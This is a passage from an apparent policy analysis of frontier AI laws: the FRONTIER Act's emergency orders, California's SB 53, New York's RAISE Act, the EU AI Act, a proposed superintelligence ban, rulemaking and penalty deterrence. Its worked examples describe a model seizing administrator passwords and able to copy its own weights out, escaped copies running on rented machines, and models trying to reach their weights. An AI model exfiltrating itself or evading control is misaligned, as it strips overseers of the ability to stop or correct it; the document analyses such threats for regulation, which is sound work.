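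The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a large harm. Read literally, this covers a model that poses a material risk today even if the harm is years away. A court might reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. Congress should clarify the definition, since it determines how early the Secretary can step in.

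Suppose a very large developer uses an unreleased model only for its own research. On 1 March its verifier finds that copies of the model have obtained administrator passwords for the company's computers and could send their own weights outside. In tests, the model has also broken into a simulated power grid in 12 of 20 attempts. The verifier concludes that the risk is imminent, and the case proceeds as follows:

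- **4 March:** The verifier's 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary run out. The company may keep using the model, and the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision.
- **6 March:** The Secretary serves a provisional order that cuts the model off from the internet and lets only the safety team run it. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but may skip this step by explaining in writing why there is no time.
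- **9 March:** Congress must have a copy of the order by this date.
- **16 March:** The company applies for a hearing on the last possible day. It may see all the information on which the Secretary relied.
- **15 April:** The Secretary must decide the case by this date. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define "adequate".
- **17 April:** The Secretary issues a final order with a written finding. It expires on 16 July unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

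If the company changes the passwords and isolates the computers in May, it can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift any restriction that the remaining risk no longer justifies.

The Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the hearing and while a provisional order is in effect, and the provisional order lapses on 20 April. If the department misses that date, the company could resume using the model, because the department cannot issue another provisional order without materially different facts. Congress could prevent this by extending the provisional order for a week or two when a decision is late.

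Section 8 also gives officials no right to inspect the company. The Under Secretary could order the verifier to check compliance, but developers below the top tier have no verifier. For them, the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, tips from staff and, for those in the large tier, their summaries of internal use.

FRONTIER would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This could conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not mention section 8. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company might argue that a shutdown order from Homeland Security was unenforceable. The department would answer that it was responding to an incident that had already happened.

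### Blocking a release

In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text by 14 September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people who knew of the talks.

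The draft would also create a *duty of care*, which would oblige developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could breach this duty even if it followed its safety framework exactly, if the framework itself was careless. It is uncertain what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model, and courts might take years to work it out, so the power to block a release would matter more in the meantime.

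Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. It can first discuss the problem with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding. The Commission has to show only that the measure is necessary and appropriate, not that a catastrophe is imminent. It can fine a company that refuses. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, but the decisions normally stay in force during the challenge.

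Both powers mainly apply to models supplied to others, so they would probably not have stopped the model in the example above, which no customer could use.

### Approval before training or release

A licensing law puts the burden of proof on the company, because it must get officials' approval before it proceeds, whereas under an emergency power it may proceed until officials stop it.

Government testing amounts to licensing only if the company needs a favourable result. U.S. Senator Hawley's bill of September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

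A legislator who wants to require licences has to decide when a company needs one. Approval before release gives officials a finished model to test, but by then the company may have used it internally for months. Approval before training covers that period and the danger that the model is stolen, but officials would have no model to test yet. They would have to judge the company's security, its plans for testing during training and its record with earlier models. A law could require both approvals and make the first one fairly quick.

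### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced on 23 September, combines a permanent ban with a pause and a licensing system. According to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

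An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some existing models arguably met that definition already. The later wording makes this less likely, but leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. It is even harder to establish whether a system could disempower humanity, since nobody can safely run the full test.

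Crowell & Moring instead describes the definition as a list of abilities, including speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. According to The Next Web, the sponsors' section-by-section summary describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. A definition based on measurable signs like these would be easier to enforce than one based on a general comparison with human intelligence.

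The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, including many models that SB 53 and FRONTIER do not cover. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also need federal approval before deploying a system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

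The length of the pause would therefore depend on hiring. A Congress that refused to fund the department, or a president who never filled its posts, could prolong the pause indefinitely. A president who opposed the pause could hurry to declare the department ready. A fixed period that only Congress could extend would be harder to manipulate.

A person who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

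The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders' office, quotes earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if safeguards fell behind. Some AI company employees support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

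The bill is unlikely to become law. Even if the new Congress passed it, Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, reportedly plans a narrower one. According to Crowell & Moring, it would prohibit models capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until Congress had put a series of safeguards in place.

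### Acting early or waiting for imminent danger

The main difficulty with an emergency power is that good evidence of danger may arrive too late for an order to help. How serious this is depends on where the model runs.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the company can usually stop it within minutes, so officials can reasonably wait for fairly strong evidence before acting. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Lieu, August 2026) quotes Lieu as arguing that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. An off switch would work on those models if somebody noticed the attack.

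But if a model has copied itself outside the company, an order to the developer would stop only the developer's copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It could be copied out over a connection of one gigabit a second in about 2.2 hours, while FRONTIER gives the verifier 72 hours just to make its referral.

An escaped copy of a model that large would still need specialised, expensive machines to run on, so the companies that rent out such machines might be able to find and stop it. But section 8 binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a cloud company that was unwittingly hosting a stolen copy. Congress could let the Secretary give orders to cloud companies too, at least for escaped or stolen models.

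Open-weight models present the same problem, with no way around it. A section 8 order would cover modified versions of a model, but it would not bind someone who had independently downloaded the weights a month earlier. The Secretary would have to issue the order before the weights were published, and might not yet know of the planned release. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply even later, because it requires an incident to have occurred. It might not cover open-weight developers who offer no hosted service.

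*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about FRONTIER, similarly complains that officials could see a lot but "still only act on large events". This is slightly overstated, because section 8 requires a risk of a large event, not the event itself. But a cautious official might still want to see some damage before suspending a valuable product.

Acting early produces more false alarms. Suppose that a warning sign, such as a model trying to reach its own weights, leads to a catastrophe in one case out of 100 if nobody intervenes. Suppose also that each 90-day suspension costs the public $2 billion in delayed benefits. Suspending every model that shows the sign would then cost $200 billion for each catastrophe prevented. That is worthwhile if the catastrophe is an epidemic that costs $10 trillion, but not if it is a $1 billion power failure. Nobody knows the real ratio of false alarms to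 true ones.

Requiring the same standard of evidence for every order seems a mistake. A law could require strong evidence to suspend a hosted model, since officials could still suspend it later. It could require much less evidence to delay an irreversible step, such as publishing weights, because a mistaken delay of a few weeks would do modest harm.

### Political abuse, delay and lost benefits

A government could use the power to stop a model to punish or favour companies for political reasons. A Secretary of Commerce could suspend the product of a company that had criticised the president, or spare one whose owner had donated to the president's campaign. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary designates, also conducts the hearing.

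The written reasons, the company's access to the evidence, the notice to Congress and the short duration of each order are useful safeguards, but a company would have little chance of getting to court for up to 45 days. No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. An exception allows constitutional challenges to section 8 itself or to the Secretary's authority, but it does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation for the company's speech.

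Congress could require a judge to approve a provisional order within a few days of service. Federal courts already handle emergencies at that speed, and an ordinary restraining order issued without notice lasts no more than 14 days. In some cases the judge would need security clearance or technical help, but could at least check that the evidence existed.

Officials can also abuse the power by not using it. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to act on a verifier's referral or to explain a refusal. An administration that wants to encourage superintelligence might ignore a well-founded warning. Requiring the Secretary to send Congress written reasons within a week of a referral would make ignoring it more awkward.

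Delay is a stronger objection to licensing than to emergency orders. The US drug regulator aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. At their recent pace, the leading AI companies would release two or three major models in that time. A slow agency could leave customers with older models that have known security flaws. One response is to give the agency a deadline and let the company release the model if the agency misses it. This protects companies from idle officials, but an understaffed agency would then approve dangerous models by default. The agency could instead have one short extension for models that cross a capability threshold.

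The benefits lost to a restriction depend on how much it covers. A hospital might still be able to use a model after an order removes the model's internet access, and customers can often return to an earlier version. A permanent ban on superintelligence would forgo any benefits such a system might have brought to medicine or science. Supporters of a ban reply that nobody would enjoy those benefits after a catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

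Opponents also say that an American pause would let China take the lead. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sanders responds by citing the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union, and his bill would make similar agreements on AI a goal of American policy. But the pause would begin immediately, and an agreement might take years. Compliance could also be harder to verify than it was for missiles, which inspectors could count. Congress could reduce the risk of losing the lead by making a long pause conditional on comparable restrictions abroad, though the United States would then be slower to act if the danger from AI turned out to be close.

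## How the duties are drafted and consulted on

Legislators often decide who has a duty and leave officials to work out what it involves. FRONTIER, for example, would require very large developers to hire an independent verifier but leave the definition of independence to a later regulation. How strict such a law is depends a good deal on who writes the regulations and whose advice they take.

### Why legislators leave out the detail

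Tests and safeguards change faster than statutes. California can change SB 53's definition of an incident only by passing a new act, while an agency can usually amend a regulation within a year or so. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for relying on licensed verifiers instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that somebody needs the power to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as to change the number.

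Vague wording also helps a bill pass. Two members of Congress who disagree about how much testing is enough can both vote for "minimum requirements" and continue the argument later before an agency.

ARI points out that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. This is a good argument against letting companies fill in the details and a weaker one against letting officials do so, although an official who sets a very low minimum would leave the same gap.

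FRONTIER would leave four important questions at least partly open.

| Question | What the bill settles | What remains for regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies are covered | Thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending | Whether to raise them |
| What a framework must contain | Nine subjects | Minimum requirements for each subject |
| How verifiers test a company | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Minimum requirements for assessments |
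| When a verifier is independent | Verifiers must demonstrate independence from the industry | Conflict-of-interest rules and disclosure of funding |

The public could comment on the minimum requirements for assessments but might never see the tests themselves, because the bill does not require the Under Secretary to publish verifiers' plans or take comments on them.

### Federal rulemaking

Section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to use *notice-and-comment rulemaking*, the ordinary procedure for federal regulations. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment in writing, considers the comments, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. Officials do not have to go by the number of comments on each side, so one letter with good data can outweigh many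 copies of the same petition.

Three rules would be due within 180 days of enactment. They would set the minimum requirements for frameworks, the system for licensing verifiers, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework triggers new duties. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August. The hypothetical timetable below would just meet that deadline.

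| Dates in 2027 | Step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 15 April | Officials draft the three rules | 45 |
| 15 April to 15 May | The White House reviews the proposals | 30 |
| 15 May to 29 June | The public comments | 45 |
| 29 June to 29 July | Officials consider the comments and revise the rules | 30 |
| 29 July to 28 August | The White House reviews the final rules | 30 |

White House staff normally have up to 90 days for each review of a significant rule, so two slow reviews could use up all 180 days.

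The timetable also depends on the Under Secretary having staff on the first day. FRONTIER mentions the position in its list of definitions but authorises no general budget for an office. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts that the result would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". The June discussion draft had given the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The draft also let CAISI pay technical experts more than usual government salaries.

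FRONTIER does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary misses the deadline. Large developers would still need a framework one year after enactment, even if the minimum requirements had not been set. The adequacy assessments would have to wait, because nobody can get a verifier's licence until there are licensing rules. State attorneys general might also have to wait for reports, because they can opt in to receive them only under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. An Under Secretary who did not want the states to receive reports could choose not to write those regulations.

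The Under Secretary must review the framework rule every year, and any change would go through notice and comment again. Expert panels on particular risks may advise on granting and revoking verifiers' licences, but the bill gives them no role in writing the framework rule. Congress could easily let them advise on that too, since advice on biology or cybersecurity would be at least as useful there.

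Companies could also challenge the final rules in court. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a vague phrase such as "minimum requirements" gives the Under Secretary less discretion than it once would have. If officials need to decide how much testing is enough, Congress should explicitly give them that power.

### The reporting rule of 2024

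In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau wanted to know about training plans, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and allowed 30 days for comments.

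The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and on President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and the rule never took effect. A rule that Congress had required would have been harder to abandon, because the new administration would have had to replace it or persuade Congress to repeal the requirement.

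### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to help companies and others draw up a code of practice by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by August, the Commission could write binding rules itself, which gave the companies a reason to take part.

The AI Office invited applications in the summer of 2024, and almost 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September. They included model developers, other businesses, academics, civil society groups and representatives of member states. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to chair four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The chairs wrote the text, and the participants commented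 on each draft in writing and at meetings.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | A short outline with many open questions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detail, with indicators for measuring whether companies comply |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Simpler structure without most of the indicators; 16 commitments on systemic risk |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Separate chapters; 10 commitments on safety and security |

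The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and civil society groups protested. The final Code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The change narrowed the Code but also brought it closer to the catastrophic risks covered by the American laws. The chairs also merged many of the commitments, so the content changed less than the drop from 16 to 10 would imply.

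The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to decide whether the Code was adequate. Both approved it on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. Neither the European Parliament nor the participants voted on the text. The Act also allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" in the EU through a formal decision on which member states vote.

The chairs finished ten weeks late, so companies had less than a month to study the final Code before their duties began. The delay was less serious because the Commission's enforcement powers started a year after the duties did.

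### California's working group

Governor Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead the working group that followed his veto of SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the group's report with them. They published a draft on 18 March 2025, with an online form for comments, and the final version on 17 June.

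Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions, so industry sent at most half. The final report also thanks 24 outside reviewers of the draft, none of whom it lists as affiliated with an AI company.

In response to comments, the group strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power, although commenters disagreed on how useful such thresholds are. It also put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents, so that serious reports would not be lost among trivial ones. It clarified that its proposed legal protection for safety research was for outside researchers, not AI companies. The group kept its comparison with tobacco and oil companies, although some commenters disliked it because AI developers voluntarily publish more about their risks.

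The summary of the comments did not name who had made them, as promised on the form. Readers can therefore tell which changes a company wanted only if it published its own submission.

The group took no position on any bill, but Senator Wiener drew on its work when he amended SB 53 in July 2025. Until then, the bill had mainly covered whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. He added duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. The act follows the group's report on transparency, incident reporting and protection for employees.

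SB 53 follows the group's advice on thresholds less closely. The group had warned against using training compute alone and against general measures of a company's size. SB 53 uses compute alone for the lighter duties and adds revenue for the heavier ones. The group also suggested that legislators consider letting officials widen the definition of an incident as they learned more. SB 53 starts with a narrow definition and gives officials no such power, so they could not widen it when the state concluded a year later that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify.

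### From discussion draft to FRONTIER

A *discussion draft* is a bill that its sponsors publish before they introduce it. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released theirs in June 2026 to get comments from industry, academia, civil society and the public. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for the plan to override state laws. She and Obernolte introduced FRONTIER 49 days later.

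The table compares FRONTIER with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER, July |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Failed safeguard | Any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures is an incident | Not an incident in itself |
| Outside checks | One licensed verifier checks both compliance and adequacy at every large developer | Large developers need a compliance audit; only very large ones also need a licensed verifier |
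| Verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Tells the attorney general within seven days | Tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Secretary may suspend or restrict a model |
| Internal use | Framework must explain how the company manages the risk, including evasion of oversight | Framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally |
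| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | None |
| State law | No state rules specifically on developing AI models, for three years | No new duties on developers in three subject areas, with no end date |
| Expiry | Transparency and verification rules lapse after three years | No expiry |

The new deadline and the emergency orders made the bill much stricter. The narrower definition of an incident may also be an improvement, because the June wording might have required a developer to report every time a user got past a filter.

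Other changes weakened the bill. Many developers that would have needed an adequacy assessment under the June draft would need only a compliance audit under FRONTIER. The sponsors also removed a clause that would have let the Secretary of Commerce set "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing catastrophic risk. A company could cite that deletion as evidence that Congress meant developers to choose their own thresholds. Courts might give the argument little weight, because nobody introduced the June draft in Congress.

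The June draft also required officials to consult academia, the open-source community, private companies and public bodies before making rules. FRONTIER drops that list and relies on notice and comment. Anyone may still comment, but officials no longer have to seek out people who would not otherwise have heard of the rule.

It is hard to know who obtained which change, because members of Congress do not have to publish the responses to a discussion draft or explain which ones they accepted. The Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* attributes the narrower pre-emption and the sharper rules on audits and reports to seven weeks of feedback. It quotes AVERI and the advocacy group Encode, which both thought the new text was better, but a press release would naturally quote satisfied people. AVERI still wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's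 *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining pre-emption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. TechNet, an association of technology executives, called the June draft "a constructive starting point".

Trahan's rewrite in November is another round of the same process. A draft can change quickly because nobody has to answer every objection, but this also means that a group without good contacts in Congress may never learn why its objection failed.

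### Britain and Australia

Governments can also promise a law and then delay consulting on it. In July 2024 the new British government promised to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers repeatedly postponed consultation on a bill, partly because of a dispute over AI and copyright and partly because they did not want to diverge from the United States. No frontier AI bill had followed by September 2026. The AI Security Institute, a government body, continues to test models, but companies give it access voluntarily.

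In September 2024 the Australian government consulted on ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human control and record-keeping, and proposed applying them to general-purpose models too. It asked whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a single AI act. In its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, about six months before OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal, the government chose none of these options. It relied on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to watch for gaps.

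### Whether companies dominate the drafting

Officials need companies' knowledge of their own models to write workable rules, but critics worry that companies will use this dependence to get the rules they want.

Companies have better access to policymakers than other groups do. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. The chairs drafting the EU Code held separate workshops with model developers, which most of the thousand participants did not get. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders in Washington the week the House draft appeared. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the same week.

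Older American regulations show a similar pattern. A 2011 study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues examined 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had well over a hundred times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. Jason and Susan Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. This does not prove that agencies gave in to pressure, because business comments may have been better informed.

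The results of the AI consultations are more mixed. The final EU Code still requires outside evaluation of many models and strong protection for weights, and Meta refused to sign it. FRONTIER gained emergency orders and a much shorter reporting deadline. OpenAI's support for mandatory adequacy assessments suggests that companies also want different things. But companies probably welcomed the loss of whistleblower protection in FRONTIER and a rule that lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, though no public record shows that they asked for either.

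This evidence suggests that companies influence the drafting but don't dominate it as a whole. They are likely to have the most influence over technical details, such as how many times a tester must try to get around a filter, because few outsiders know enough to challenge the companies on these. They have less control over prominent provisions that journalists and advocacy groups can easily follow.

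Independent chairs, like those in the EU, keep companies from writing the text, but the chairs still depend on them for information. Officials could publish a record of every meeting and every document they receive. This would cost little and let rivals and researchers check a company's claims, but it would not give poorer groups more time to comment. California's utilities regulator addresses that problem by paying groups whose contributions help it reach a decision. An AI regulator could do the same with fees from developers.

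Officials who can run the tests themselves would be most useful. If a company claims that a proposed test would take six months, a regulator with its own engineers and computing power can check by running it. Hiring those engineers requires salaries closer to those at AI companies, which the June draft allowed but FRONTIER does not mention.

### Speed and legitimacy

The longer a consultation takes, the more models developers can release before the rules are finished. At their recent pace, they would release one or two major models while the Under Secretary wrote FRONTIER's first rules. The House sponsors revised their draft in seven weeks, while the EU chairs took more than nine months.

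A rule made in haste may also not last as long. A court may strike down a regulation if the agency skipped a step, and people who had no chance to object are more likely to fight it afterwards. Haste also makes mistakes more likely. FRONTIER's definition of affiliates contains an apparent drafting mistake that was already in the June draft and remained after seven weeks of public comment, though a longer review might have caught it.

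Congress could balance speed and consultation by separating the urgent rules from the difficult ones. Federal law already lets agencies issue a rule immediately for good cause and take comments afterwards, but courts read that exception narrowly. Congress could expressly allow this approach for simple matters, such as the form for reporting an incident. Those rules could take effect within 30 days and expire after a year unless the Under Secretary had considered the comments and reissued the rules. Rules on licensing verifiers and on the minimum contents of frameworks would still go through full notice and comment, because a bad rule on either could give the public false confidence in a dangerous model.

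## Penalties, enforcers and the conflict between state and federal law

A duty to report incidents or follow a safety framework changes a company's behaviour only if someone can discover a breach and make it expensive. In the United States, this is mostly the job of attorneys general, who have to persuade a court to impose a penalty. In the EU, the European Commission investigates companies and fines them itself. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue that broke one promise in its framework would risk a penalty of up to $1 million in California and up to $1.2 billion in the EU.

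### Who can sue and for how much

| Instrument | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| FRONTIER, most duties | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER, registration | Same | $10,000 per day |
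| FRONTIER, emergency orders | US attorney general | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for a wilful violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million per day; $20 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) lists the breaches that California's attorney general can sue over: a missing or defective document, a false statement, an unreported incident, and a failure to follow the company's own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the breach was and applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but this clause sets no penalty if they don't.

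New York's clause covers the same breaches and also applies only to large developers (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under RAISE (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but the attorney general brings the lawsuits.

Legislators in California and New York cut their maximum fines by 90%. The maximum in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's legislature had set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, then lowered them to $1 million and $3 million in the 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster.

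Neither state's penalty clause specifies how to count a continuing breach. If a company leaves a promised monitoring system switched off for 200 days, the attorney general may count 200 violations, but the company's lawyers will argue there was only one. FRONTIER treats each day as a separate violation, so the same breach could cost up to $200 million.

FRONTIER's penalties for very large developers apply to breaches of seven listed subsections of the section on outside verification. The list omits the subsections that require a developer to keep its records for five years and to show officials the unredacted assessment. The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to hand over the assessment, but could not seek a fine if the company had refused to do so. One of the seven listed subsections only lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, so developers cannot violate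 it. The drafters may have cited the wrong subsection letters.

### Investigators

An enforcer also needs a way to find out what happened. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas under the state's general laws, as he did to OpenAI in September. FRONTIER gives federal officials no power to subpoena a developer's records before suing, so they would rely on the reports companies file, the outside auditors, and the verifiers, who may refer violations to the attorney general.

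Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a company for ignoring these requests, answering them falsely or breaching the main duties, if the breach was intentional or negligent. According to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies that did not sign the Code of Practice may receive more requests because officials know less about how they comply. At present this mainly affects Meta.

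The European Commission gathers the evidence, decides whether there was a breach and sets the fine. This is faster than a lawsuit and lets the staff who understand the models handle the whole case, but it also means the same body accuses and judges the company. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

FRONTIER's state enforcers are meant to act when the federal government does not. The June discussion draft had the same arrangement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) compares it with the Clean Air Act and describes it as a way to avoid a "single point of failure". But the US attorney general could stop a state's case. If federal lawyers sue over the same violations, the state's lawsuit is suspended, and it resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.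 An administration friendly to a company could therefore end the state's case by suing the company and settling for a small sum. Congress could require a judge to find any such settlement adequate before it binds the states.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

A hypothetical company with $40 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework to test each model for 60 days before release. A rival is about to launch a similar model, so the company releases its own at once and runs the tests while customers are using it. The early release earns it an extra $120 million in profit. We assume that the breach lasts 60 days, that a Californian court counts it as one violation, and that releasing the model before testing it also breaches the AI Act.

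| Regime | Maximum penalty | Probability of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 12,000%, which is impossible |
| FRONTIER | $60 million | 200%, which is impossible |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 10% |

In California and under the federal bill, the company would profit from the early release even if it were certain to be caught. Better audits would not change this, because they raise only the chance of being caught. The $10 million maximum penalty that California's legislators first considered would also have been too small to make the early release unprofitable.

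Even if the breach lasts longer, FRONTIER's daily fine does not cancel the gain as long as the company keeps earning from it. Each day adds $2 million in extra profit and at most $1 million in fines. The company's ordinary revenue is about $110 million a day, so a breach that raised daily profit by just 1% of that revenue would bring in more than the fine.

The same fine works well for enforcing paperwork requirements. Suppose a company would save $500,000 in staff time and legal advice by not reporting an incident. If it still hasn't reported 30 days after the deadline, FRONTIER allows a fine of up to $30 million, so a 2% chance of detection is enough for the expected fine to exceed the savings. Under SB 53, the chance would have to exceed 50%. A company that fears losing customers over the incident has more to gain by not reporting it, so deterring it would take a larger fine or a higher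 risk of discovery.

These figures use the maximum penalties, which enforcers rarely obtain. If the Commission fined the company a tenth of the maximum, the penalty would equal the $120 million gain, and the violation would be profitable on average unless the company was certain to be caught.

For small companies, the EU's alternative maximum fine of €15 million matters more than the percentage, because it exceeds 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A laboratory with €30 million in yearly revenue could be fined up to half its yearly revenue.

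Companies face deterrents other than fines. Under FRONTIER, courts can order a company to comply, and an order to withdraw the model until the tests were finished would remove most of the gain from the violation. Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly let it break the law, even if the fine is smaller than the profit. A lawsuit also exposes internal documents, and many large customers would hesitate to buy from a supplier that had lied about its tests. Small fines may therefore work better than one would expect from the table, though a legislator who relies on reputational damage to deter companies does not need to set a fine at all.

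Reports from employees can make violations more likely to be detected, but SB 53 offers employees little in return. Under the act, a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can win only a court order and lawyers' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). The federal securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year, so a reward scheme would need larger fines.

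### Harm too large to pay for

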